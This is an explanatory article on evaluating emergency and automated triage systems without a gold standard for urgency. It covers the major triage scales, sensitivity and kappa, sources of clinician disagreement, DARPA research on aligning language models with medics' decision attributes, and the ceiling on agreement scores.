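# How to evaluate triage systems when urgency has no objective ground truth

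## What a triage system does and how one is tested

Triage is sorting patients by how soon they need care. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice goes back to the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s, according to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), a training manual for nurses. Civilian hospitals adopted it much later. *Emergency department triage revisited* (FitzGerald, Jelinek and colleagues, 2010) traces the first written record of systematic triage in emergency medicine to Baltimore in the early 1960s. A triage system is anything that assigns patients to levels of urgency, whether a person, a set of rules or a program.

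Emergency departments need triage because they cannot control how many people arrive or when. If staff saw everyone in order of arrival, a patient with a heart attack could wait behind one with a sprained ankle. A nurse therefore assesses patients as they arrive and decides the order in which they are seen. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) allow two to five minutes for this assessment, which is not meant to produce a diagnosis. The nurse bases the decision on the patient's complaint, general appearance and perhaps a few vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure.

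Urgency differs from severity, which is how ill the patient is. FitzGerald and colleagues contrast a dislocated knee that cuts off the blood supply to the leg with terminal cancer. The knee is urgent because putting the joint back quickly relieves pain and may save the limb. Terminal cancer is as severe as illness gets, but an hour's wait will rarely change its course. Urgency therefore depends on what treatment can still achieve and how much harm delay would do, neither of which is determined by the disease alone. Many scales and studies do not clearly distinguish urgency from severity, or use "acuity" for either.

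The number of levels goes back to Australian observers who saw triage nurses do five distinct things: call a doctor at once, give the patient to the next free doctor, put the file at the front of the pile, put it in its ordinary place, or suggest help elsewhere. Ipswich Hospital in Queensland then built a scale on a single question, whether a doctor should see the patient within seconds, minutes, an hour, hours or days. When the national college adopted the scale in 1994, it replaced those words with waiting-time standards, partly because it did not want to seem to condone a wait of days. The borders between levels are conventions based on what staff can do and what the public will accept, not on physiological thresholds.

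### The four main emergency scales

Nurses using the Australasian Triage Scale judge what harm a delay could do. Category 1 patients need care immediately, and the maximum waits for categories 2 to 5 are 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. For instance, a patient belongs in category 3 if their condition may come to threaten life or limb unless treatment starts within 30 minutes. Pain also counts in its own right, and the guidelines call for relieving very severe pain within 10 minutes as a matter of humane practice. The patient's most urgent feature determines the category, even if everything else looks reassuring.

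The **Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale** is based on the Australian scale. A nurse picks the presenting complaint from a standard list, then applies "modifiers", some general (vital signs, pain, how an injury happened) and some specific to the complaint. For example, *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines* (Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues, 2017) raises chest pain that does not seem to come from the heart to level 2 if the patient describes it as ripping or tearing. This is meant to keep nurses from missing a tear in the aorta. Patients should be seen immediately at level 1 and within 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes at levels 2 to 5. The scale deliberately favours more urgent levels. Shared Health's *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023), from Manitoba, tells users to choose whichever fitting complaint allows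 the most urgent level, and Bullard and colleagues accept that many patients in levels 2 and 3 would come to no harm from a longer wait. The Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians has since revised the guidelines, and its *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report* describes the 2025 version as the largest modernisation in more than a decade.

The **Manchester Triage System**, common in Europe, consists of 52 flowcharts with names like "Headache" and "Shortness of breath". The nurse chooses a chart and reads down a ranked list of signs, called discriminators, until one fits. That sign sets the urgency level, and the same sign leads to the same level on every chart. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) gives the longest permitted wait as 240 minutes. The nurse still has to judge which chart suits the patient and whether, say,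 the pain is "severe".

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the **Emergency Severity Index**, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). It takes the nurse through up to four decisions.

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
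3. How many kinds of resource will the visit take? Blood tests and an X-ray make two kinds; five different blood tests make one. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs abnormal enough to reconsider the level?

The American index sets no waiting times. Its third step forecasts workload, which differs from the harm of waiting. A patient who needs only an injection may be as able to wait as one who also needs a scan. The meaning of "Level 3" therefore differs between systems. It means a wait of at most 30 minutes on the Australasian and Canadian scales, at most 60 minutes on the Manchester system, and on the American index a guess that the patient will need at least two kinds of resource.

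### Automated triage

Symptom checkers are one form of triage program, used by the public, that asks questions and advises where to seek help. *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016) describes an early one, babylon check, from the British company babylon. The user picks a body part and answers multiple-choice questions. Certain answers, or combinations such as chest pain with shortness of breath, are "red flags" that immediately trigger advice to go to hospital. Other answers add or subtract points from a score of "clinical worry", and the total helps to decide between a family doctor, a pharmacist and rest at home. The program displays the most urgent of all the outcomes triggered by the answers. Medical experts first set the points by intuition, and the developers later tuned them. Middleton and colleagues acknowledge that triage below the emergency line is inherently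 subjective.

*Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes a later app based on the Manchester flowcharts. Its developers rewrote the discriminators for 11 common complaints as plain yes/no questions and left out complaints, such as injuries, that call for an examination or a measurement. Chatbots built on large language models don't use fixed questions. People describe their symptoms in their own words and the chatbot replies in prose, so the tester has to decide what level of urgency the reply indicates.

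Outcome-prediction tools in emergency departments estimate the chance of a later event from what staff know when a patient arrives. *Development of a Triage-Level Predictive Model for Hospitalization in the Emergency Department* uses age, vital signs, time and mode of arrival, the nurse's own triage level and other items to predict which patients will be admitted to hospital. Somebody still has to choose the probability at which a patient counts as urgent. AI agents, a newer kind of program, work through incoming material without a person starting each case. An agent might sort the messages that patients send to a clinic, or read blood pressure and oxygen levels from devices at home, and pick out the messages or readings a nurse should look at that day.

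The lowest triage level carries a different risk when a symptom checker or message-sorting agent assigns it, because a clinician may never review the case. In an emergency department, patients at that level wait a long time, but nurses are nearby and a clinician eventually sees them. Bullard and colleagues objected on similar grounds when Canadian administrators wanted to use triage levels to send people away from emergency departments. Hospitals admit 3 to 10% of level 4 patients and 1 to 4% of level 5 patients, so a scale that is safe for ordering a queue may be unsafe for deciding whom to turn away.

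### Reference standards and gold standards

Testers evaluate any of these systems by comparing its output with a reference standard, which is the answer they score it against, whether or not that answer is true. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), an article in The Lancet Digital Health, is stricter. It says a reference standard should be the best method available, either a widely accepted gold standard or, failing that, a proxy that closely tracks the clinical outcome. Where testers have only a weaker comparison, the article advises them to report agreement instead of "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity", advice that would apply to much of what the triage literature calls accuracy.

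Diagnosis often has a gold standard. If a scan suggests cancer, a surgeon can take a piece of tissue for a pathologist to examine. Pathologists sometimes disagree, but the tumour was there on the day of the scan, and they can re-examine the slide. Urgency can't be checked this way because it concerns what would have happened had the patient waited. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that there is probably no "correct" triage answer for an individual patient, and hence no gold standard.

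### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Researchers nonetheless use the measures of diagnostic testing, which are easiest to follow with numbers. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 are urgent according to the reference standard.

| | Reference: urgent | Reference: non-urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System: urgent** | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| **System: non-urgent** | 20 | 810 | 830 |
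| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the system calls urgent (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it calls non-urgent (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of patients whom the system calls urgent who are in fact urgent (80 of 170, or 47%).

Under-triage means assigning a patient to a less urgent level than the reference standard does, and over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. The table has 20 under-triaged patients and 90 over-triaged patients. According to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care, under-triage endangers the patient, while over-triage endangers the others in the queue. The 20 under-triaged patients are 2% of all patients and 20% of the urgent ones, and an author may call either figure "the under-triage rate", so the denominator of a published rate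 needs checking.

Positive predictive value also depends on the proportion of patients who are urgent. Suppose the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used where only 20 in 1,000 patients are urgent. It finds 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so its predictive value drops from 47% to 14%. A tool that nurses trust in a specialist hospital could therefore become a nuisance in an app for the general public.

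Triage scales have five levels and the table has two, so researchers merge the levels into two groups. Zachariasse and colleagues, who studied 288,663 visits to three hospitals in Rotterdam and Lisbon, counted the top two Manchester levels as high urgency and the other three as low. Van Veen and Moll (2009), in *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care*, defend the practice by arguing that confusing levels 1 and 2 matters less than assigning a level 2 patient to level 3 or below. The resulting score doesn't count errors between levels in the same group.

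Collapsing triage levels into two groups can also change which hospital looks best. Zachariasse and colleagues first compared triage levels with a three-category reference. Adult triage matched it most often at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, in 61.6% of cases, against 51.7% at the Lisbon hospital. After collapsing, Erasmus MC had the lowest sensitivity for high urgency, at 0.47, and Lisbon had the highest, at 0.87. Part of that gap may come from the records, since Lisbon lacked data on emergency surgery and on one type of high-dependency admission, both of which placed patients in the top reference category in Rotterdam.

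### Agreement and kappa

Other studies measure how consistently clinicians assign urgency levels, without judging whether those levels are correct. Inter-rater agreement is how often different clinicians assign the same case the same level, and intra-rater agreement is how often one clinician does so on a second look. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of cases that match. It overstates consistency when most patients belong in one category, because two people who guessed would often match too.

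Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two nurses see the same 100 patients, each calls 80 of them non-urgent, and they give 80 patients the same label. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "non-urgent" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "urgent" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

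The kappa is low, even though the nurses agree on four patients out of five, because they agree on few of the urgent ones. The figures imply that both nurses said "non-urgent" for 70 patients and both said "urgent" for 10, with 10 disagreements in each direction. At least one nurse thought 30 patients were urgent, and they agreed on only 10 of those. If each nurse had called half the patients urgent, the same 80% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. This is why kappas from departments with very different patients are hard to compare.

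Unweighted kappa counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 the same as one between levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. With linear weights, the penalty for a four-level gap is four times that for a one-level gap; with quadratic weights, it is sixteen times. The statistic is then 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. The choice of weights affects the result, and authors do not always report it. In one Canadian study that van Veen and Moll review, two raters simultaneously triaged each of 499 children, and kappa was 0.55 with linear weights and 0.61 with quadratic weights.

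Both versions are symmetrical, so they treat a disagreement the same way whichever rating was more urgent. Some researchers who use kappa to compare a triage system with a reference have therefore proposed weights that penalize under-triage more than over-triage. Whatever the weights, kappa still measures agreement rather than correctness, and two nurses who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

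### The stand-ins for truth

Without a gold standard, testers use three kinds of substitute. The first is the judgement of clinicians, either a single expert or a panel, given at the bedside or afterwards from the notes. The second is a later outcome, or proxy outcome. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* (Simon, Schvartsman and colleagues, 2022) lists death, admission to hospital or intensive care, length of stay, use of resources and the cost of the visit. The third is a written case, or vignette, with an answer key, like the practice scenarios in the Australian training kit. These kinds can overlap, as when Middleton and colleagues tested babylon check on 102 vignettes and took the majority vote of three clinicians as the "gold standard" for each one, which made the answer key itself a panel's opinion.

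The choice of reference standard can affect the results more than the triage system being tested. Zachariasse and colleagues scored adult triage decisions at Erasmus MC against death in the department or admission to intensive care, and found a sensitivity of 0.80. When they scored the same nurses' decisions about the same patients against a broader definition of high urgency, which added abnormal vital signs, emergency surgery and high-dependency care, sensitivity was 0.47.

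## Why clinicians disagree about urgency, and by how much

Changing the reference standard could move the Rotterdam nurses' sensitivity so far because no observable fact establishes how urgent a patient was. Calling a patient urgent means claiming that delay would do harm. Suppose a 55-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain that began an hour ago, and the nurse hesitates between levels 2 and 3 of the Australasian scale, which allow waits of 10 and 30 minutes. Choosing level 2 means judging that the extra 20 minutes could hurt him. If *H*(*t*) is the harm he suffers when treatment starts after *t* minutes, his urgency depends on the difference *H*(30) − *H*(10). His treatment can start only once, so at most one of these values can be observed, and nobody can calculate the difference for him, however complete his medical record is.

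A trial could estimate the average effect of waiting on similar patients by making a random half of them wait longer. But Viana, Bragança and colleagues (2023) say in *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* that "true" urgency is impossible to measure, because it would be unethical to study what delayed treatment does to a patient. In their data, which cover six years of visits to a children's emergency department in Portugal, fifteen children died, and nurses had put all but one of them in level 1. The nurse put the remaining child, who had several other illnesses and had been transferred from another hospital, in level 2. A doctor arrived six minutes later, and the child died after 17 hours. Whether this was under-triage depends on how much difference those six minutes made, which no record can show.

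Now suppose that blood tests rule out a heart attack in the man with chest pain, and the doctor settles on a strained muscle. In hindsight, he could have waited all afternoon. The nurse was still right to hurry if enough men of that age who arrive with that pain are having a heart attack. The relevant quantity is the expected harm of waiting given what the nurse knows at the time, or E[*H*(30) − *H*(10) | information at triage]. It can be high even for a patient whom waiting would not have harmed. A reviewer who reads the whole file afterwards can easily switch from judging this expected harm to judging the harm that waiting would actually have caused.

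His urgency also depends on where he is. In a hospital that can open a blocked artery at any hour, he may lose heart muscle during a 20-minute wait. In a clinic three hours by road from such a hospital, the doctor can do less for him, and the pressing task may be to call an ambulance. Twomey's Cape Town doctoral thesis, *Performance characteristics of the South African Triage Scale (Adult version)* (2011), places triage on a continuum of resources. After a disaster, when the injured far outnumber the staff, triage aims at the greatest good for the greatest number. In intensive care, it concentrates on the individual patient. Emergency departments lie in between, closer to the disaster end in poorer countries. After a train crash, staff might rightly leave a man with chest pain waiting a long time if he can walk and talk.

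Clinicians who agree on all the medical facts can still disagree about urgency. Suppose that of 1,000 men who arrive looking like this one, 30 are having a heart attack, and that making all 1,000 wait 30 minutes instead of 10 would seriously harm one of them (the figures are invented). One nurse finds that harm unacceptable and chooses level 2. Another chooses level 3 because moving 1,000 men up the queue pushes other patients back. The nurses disagree about how much risk a department should accept, and no test on the patient could settle that.

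How urgently a patient needs care is a different question from how ill he is, although studies often measure illness instead. *Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores for emergency department triage* compares a triage scale with an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and concedes that its outcome measures reflect severity more than the need for urgent care. Early warning scores are designed to detect patients who will do badly, so such outcomes may favour them over triage scales. They might compare less well if judged against an expert panel's view of urgency.

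### What "validity" means without a true value

A triage system is valid if it measures urgency, which is hard to show when nobody can observe urgency directly. In a 2007 article on this problem, reprinted in Twomey's thesis, Twomey, Lee Wallis and Jonathan Myers distinguish two ways of testing a scale. One is criterion validity, which is agreement with a gold standard. They consider this out of reach for triage because too much happens between arrival and discharge, including the wait, the quality of the treatment and social reasons for keeping someone in hospital.

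Researchers fall back on construct validity when they can't directly observe what a scale is meant to measure, such as pain or anxiety. They work out what should be true if the scale measures it, then check whether it is. For example, patients in the upper triage levels should go to intensive care more often than patients in the lower ones. Twomey, Wallis and Myers classify two common methods as tests of construct validity: comparison with later outcomes and comparison with answers that experts have agreed on. They distrust outcomes because good treatment changes them, especially in countries with poor records and uneven care. For those countries they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They acknowledge that a method designed to produce consensus may hide an important minority view.

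*Validating obstetric triage systems, what are we really measuring* describes face validity as an informal, subjective form of validity that rests on the expertise of the people developing the system. The designers of a scale will usually think it looks right, so face validity is weak evidence that the scale is valid.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Viana and colleagues count comparison with an expert panel as criterion validity, whereas the 2007 article counts it as construct validity. Twomey's thesis itself later reports "substantial criterion validity" for the South African scale based on its agreement with two local experts. A triage study can therefore report criterion validity without having had a gold standard, so readers need to check what criterion it used.

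In *Challenges in the validation of triage systems at emergency departments*, Moll (2010) compares triage systems with the prediction rules used in diagnostic research. Those rules usually cover a narrow group of patients and a single disease, whereas a triage system must sort all emergency patients, whatever their complaint, into levels that represent different prognoses. Experts wrote the major systems by consensus and hospitals adopted them widely, but most studies have checked only whether nurses agree with one another. Moll proposes that researchers first choose the best proxy for prognosis as the reference standard, then revise the rules against it, using several patient features together. They would then test the revised rules in other hospitals and measure the effect on care.

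Moll's programme would give triage rules a firmer basis than committee opinion, but its first step substitutes prognosis for urgency. A man who is treated in time for a heart attack has a good prognosis because doctors did not let him wait. Diagnostic methods can measure how well a rule predicts the chosen proxy, but whether that proxy represents urgency is still a matter of judgement.

### Sources of disagreement

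Some disagreement comes from missing information. Two nurses who read "man, 55, chest pain" may picture different men, one pale and sweating, the other chatting to his wife, but they may agree once they learn his pulse and see his face. Other disagreement comes from how nurses interpret the triage scale. Both may know that he rates his pain at eight out of ten while sitting comfortably, and still differ over whether that is "severe pain" under the rules. More facts about him won't help there, but clearer wording or joint training might. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that education, guidelines and algorithms have reduced variation but that significant inconsistency remains, which they attribute to the many different factors that make a patient urgent.

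In an exercise in Twomey's thesis, two experts from the group behind the South African scale independently rated 100 written cases and agreed on every one. Five emergency physicians and ten nursing assistants, all trained on the scale, matched the experts' ratings 75% of the time on average, with 10% under-triage and 15% over-triage. The experts knew the scale in depth, but they also knew which resources each patient had used, how long the patient had stayed in hospital and where the patient had gone afterwards, none of which a nurse could know at triage. Their agreement may owe as much to this extra information as to a shared understanding of the rules.

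Clinicians who have the same facts and read the scale in the same way can still disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk, as did the two nurses who agreed on the odds for the man with chest pain. Studies of agreement rarely isolate this cause, because a one-level difference between two ratings looks the same whether one nurse was more cautious or misread the flowchart.

Individual clinicians also rate the same case differently at different times. Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues (1999), in *How reliable is emergency department triage?*, used actors' scripts in place of patients and presented the same five cases to emergency staff twice over six weeks. Of the 12 nurses who completed both rounds, only four gave every case the same level the second time. Matching all five is a strict test, since a nurse who repeats any single rating with a probability of 80% will repeat all five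 only about a third of the time. The nurses' overall intra-rater agreement was 0.757. This estimate is rough because only 19 of the original 37 participants, including physicians, returned for the second round.

Few researchers have asked the same raters to triage the same cases twice. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a meta-analysis, found no study of children's triage that reported whether raters gave the same answer the second time. This matters for interpreting all the other figures, because a nurse who wavers between two levels will sometimes disagree with a colleague who holds the same views.

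### The HealthBench analysis

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace disagreement among physicians to its sources. It analyses 60,896 yes-or-no judgements from HealthBench, a large OpenAI test set, in which 186 physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. In the group about emergency referrals, the closest to triage, they disagreed on 25.8%, the second-highest rate of seven groups.

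Physicians had separately labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which let Borgohain and Mariathas compare 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

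Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Supplying the missing facts in test cases would remove only a small part of the disagreement, because physicians still agreed on 72% of the poorly specified cases and disagreed on 13% of the cases with no uncertainty. The uncertainty label explains only about 3% of the variance, so it hardly helps to predict whether two physicians will disagree on a particular case.

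How strict or lenient physicians generally were also explained little, accounting for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements. Differences between the criteria accounted for another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from particular cases or from chance. No physician saw the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate settled differences of opinion from physicians' inconsistency with themselves. They suspect that inconsistency is a substantial part, and cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

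The result about medical ambiguity can't be assumed to hold for triage. When the medicine is unclear, physicians can agree that a good chatbot answer says so. A triage nurse still has to assign the patient a level, so ambiguity could divide nurses who would have agreed about the chatbot. The comparison is also limited because 94% of all cases had exactly two graders. With only two votes, a case on which most physicians would agree looks as contested as an evenly divided one if one of the two graders holds the minority view.

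### Agreement on the main scales

*Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review of research published up to March 2009, collected ten studies of agreement in adult triage. The reviewers rated nine as low quality and one as moderate. Seven of the studies concern the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales. The last column shows the percentage agreement at each level where a study gave comparable figures.

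| Scale, country and year | Cases | Raters | Kappa | Agreement at levels 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, Canada 1999 | 50 written | 10 nurses, 10 doctors | 0.80, weighted | – |
| Canadian, Canada 2002 | 42 written | 5 nurses, 5 doctors, 10 ambulance staff | 0.77, weighted | 78 / 49 / 37 / 41 / 49 |
| Canadian, Sweden 2005 | 18 written | 423 nurses | 0.46, unweighted | 85 / 40 / 35 / 32 / 65 |
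| Canadian and its computerised version, Canada 2005 | 693 live | 73 nurses | 0.20, unweighted | 50 / 9 / 54 / 73 / 7 |
| Canadian, computerised, Canada 2006 | 569 live | nurses, number unknown | 0.40, unweighted | 63 / 50 / 60 / 69 / 44 |
| Australasian, Australia 2000 | 10 written | 31 nurses | – | 60 / 58 / 79 / 55 / 39 |
| Manchester, Netherlands 2008 | 50 written | 55 nurses | 0.48, unweighted | – |

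The Canadian scale appears in five rows, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.80. The two highest values are weighted and the three lowest are not, so the range does not by itself show that some departments use the scale better than others. An invented example shows how much weighting alone can change kappa. Two nurses rate the same 100 patients on a five-level scale. Each puts 5 patients in level 1, 20 in level 2, 40 in level 3, 25 in level 4 and 10 in level 5. They agree on 60 patients and differ by exactly one level on the other 40.

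- Unweighted kappa is (0.60 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275) = 0.45.
- With linear weights, the average observed penalty is 0.40 levels and the average expected by chance is 1.105, so kappa is 1 − 0.40 / 1.105 = 0.64.
- With quadratic weights, the penalty expected by chance rises to 2.055 while the observed one stays at 0.40, so kappa is 0.81.

Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects to weighted kappa for this reason. Most patients fall in the middle of the scale, so disagreements of three or four levels hardly ever occur. Weighted kappa is higher because nurses avoid errors they had little opportunity to make, and the common one-level disagreements lower it only slightly, even though these can matter a great deal. Suppose that 14 of the 40 disagreements in the example are between levels 2 and 3, where researchers often divide urgent from non-urgent patients. The two nurses would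 then disagree about 14 of the 32 patients whom at least one of them called urgent, despite a quadratic kappa of 0.81. Weighting is still reasonable in principle, but a study that reports both weighted and unweighted kappa, along with the full table of ratings, lets readers judge for themselves.

The usual verbal labels for kappa add to the confusion. Twomey describes three published schemes, which label a value of 0.5 "moderate", "fair to good" and "fair" respectively, and considers the thresholds arbitrary.

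Nurses who rate written cases tend to agree more on the most and least urgent cases than on those in between. In the Swedish study they agreed on 85% of ratings at level 1 and 65% at level 5, but on only 32 to 40% at the middle levels. The first Canadian study shows the same pattern, with weighted kappas for nurses of 0.73 at level 1, 0.66 at level 5 and 0.52 to 0.57 at the levels between. A case such as cardiac arrest leaves little room for disagreement. Ratings of a middle-level case can also differ in both directions, because there are levels above and below it. The Australian study is an exception, with the highest agreement at level 3, but it used only ten cases, an average of two per level, so one oddly written case could produce that result.

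The pattern did not hold for live patients in the Canadian study of 693 patients, where agreement was 73% at level 4 but only 9% at level 2 and 7% at level 5. The most likely explanation is that the outer levels are rare in practice. Nurses in Viana and colleagues' hospital put 90% of children in levels 3 and 4 and only 0.2% in level 1. Two nurses who both favour the common levels will often agree there by chance, while a single stray rating greatly lowers agreement at a rare level. Written cases usually include a higher share of emergencies than a real waiting room, so their average agreement may be a poor guide to agreement in everyday practice.

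Agreement percentages for single triage levels may also not be comparable across studies. In *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, the level-by-level figures for the Dutch study and for an American study of 5,123 patients add up to about 67 or 68%. This suggests that they are shares of all cases, whereas the other studies give the rate of agreement within each level. If so, the American study's 0.13% agreement at level 1 would mean that level 1 patients were rare, and it couldn't be used to judge how often the raters agreed on them.

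It is unclear whether clinicians agree more when triaging live patients or written cases. Among the unweighted kappas in the table, those from live studies (0.20 and 0.40) are lower than those from written cases (0.46 and 0.48). But the highest kappa in the review, a weighted 0.87, comes from pairs of American nurses who rated 423 live patients on a different five-level scale. The studies differ in design, triage scale, training and patients, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

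Each design has a known weakness. Written cases omit what a nurse sees, such as a patient's colour or way of breathing. *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, a study from Hong Kong, avoided this by having extra raters watch real triage. But these raters could not question the patient, so they depended on the questions the duty nurse thought to ask. Hearing the same answers may make their ratings more alike. Being watched may also have made the nurses more careful. No patient in the highest category arrived during the study.

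For the American index, a meta-analysis cited in *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* put reliability at 0.791, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.787 to 0.795. The interval is narrow because of the amount of data, and a single hospital could still get a different result. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, two nurses who rated 20 patients on the same index reached a kappa of 0.605. *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* is a commentary on another team's study, which compared the index with a French scale. When raters in that study assessed the same written cases twice, the unweighted kappa between the two occasions averaged just 0.33 for nurses and 0.18 for nursing students. The commentary suggests that poorly structured cases may partly explain these low figures, because raters can judge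 a case differently each time if its symptoms or vital signs are left undefined.

### Matching a chosen decision-maker: In the Moment

If clinicians disagree partly because they have different priorities, a tester can ask whose answers a system resembles instead of looking for the right answer. In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, takes this approach to battlefield triage. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows the idea from medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. Researchers there call software comparable to a human if the line it draws falls within the spread of the experts' lines. In the Moment set out to evaluate decisions the same way, first in scenarios about small military units and later in scenarios about mass casualties.

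*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of 62 triage scenarios. Each tests one of six attributes of a decision-maker, such as risk aversion, fairness, sticking to protocol or "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who behaved well. The choices in each scenario represent a high or low degree of the attribute, and alignment accuracy is the percentage of scenarios in which the system picks the choice that matches the target degree. To steer a language model towards high risk aversion, for example, Hu and colleagues described that attitude in its instructions. They drew five answers this way and five more with the opposite instructions, then counted each of the first five as a vote for the choice it picked and each of the second five as a vote against.

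Without steering, Llama 2 13B, the largest of the four models tested, picked the "high" choice 49% of the time and the "low" choice 51%. It picked the high choice 83% of the time when steered toward high, and the low choice 86% of the time when steered toward low. A smaller model, Falcon 7B, stayed below 50% on both targets. These models are old, and the result mainly shows that instructions can change a system's priorities. The score also depends on an answer key again, because each scenario's author decided which choice counted as "high" and at least one other researcher reviewed the decision. The key now labels attitudes, which may be easier to judge than urgency.

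A high score does not imply good triage. *ALIGN* (2025), which uses the same scenarios, describes one in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him both need treatment. The thief has the worse injuries, and the unsteered system treats him first. The system instructed to value moral desert treats the other patient first because that patient has more "moral merit". It matches its target perfectly by disregarding the medical reason for treating the thief first.

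Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measure the match with real people. A medic answers a series of triage dilemmas, each answer receives a score on an attribute, and a smoothing method turns the scores into a curve that shows how often the medic leans which way. The researchers do the same for the AI system and compare the two curves, *P* and *Q*, with a statistic called Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *M* as the average of the two curves, it is

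JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 if the curves are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 if they do not overlap. Using whole curves preserves the difference between a medic who always takes the middle course and one who swings between extremes, which an average would hide.

The programme then tested whether people trust a system more if it decides as they do. In a first trial with 32 military and civilian clinicians, this alignment did not significantly predict trust. The trial used about 12 dilemmas per attribute, although Cohn and colleagues had estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. In a later evaluation with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust for the wish to save as many lives as possible, but not for concern with survivors' quality of life. When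 the researchers changed how they scored the attributes and reanalysed the same data, alignment predicted trust for both. They devised the new scoring in response to the disappointing result, so the new finding needs confirmation in new participants.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Alignment again predicted trust, but weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to choose between an aligned and an unsteered system, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a preference too slight to change trust ratings much can still decide a forced choice. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors, gives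 85% as the target for the second phase, up from 60%.

The medics preferred a system with priorities like their own, which could include their mistakes. Several of the attributes that McVay and colleagues tested, such as favouring casualties from one's own unit, are also unrelated to the harm of waiting. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, British medics faced similar choices in trials in October 2025, including whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. They judged whether they would delegate to another "medic", and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system.

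## How an unreliable reference limits the measured score

When testers score a triage system against clinicians' opinions, disagreement among the clinicians lowers the score, even for a flawless system. Testers can calculate how much from how often the clinicians choose each level.

### The agreement ceiling

Take the man with chest pain again, and suppose that 60% of nurses would put him in level 3, 30% in level 2 and 10% in level 4 (invented figures). The nurses in the Swedish study of the Canadian scale were at least as divided over its middle levels. Write *p*(*k*) for the share of nurses who choose level *k*. Two nurses drawn at random both choose level *k* with probability *p*(*k*)², so the probability that they agree is

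Σ *p*(*k*)² = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

Now let a system take the place of one nurse. If it puts the man in level *k*, it matches a randomly drawn nurse with probability *p*(*k*). Its best choice is the most popular level, which gives

max *p*(*k*) = 0.60

No system can expect to score more than 60% on patients like this man, because 40% of nurses give an answer other than the most common one and nothing about him indicates which nurse the tester will draw. This highest expected score, called the agreement ceiling, is never lower than the chance that two clinicians agree. If *p*(*k*) is the share of clinicians who give answer *k*, that chance is Σ *p*(*k*)², a weighted average of the values *p*(*k*), so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

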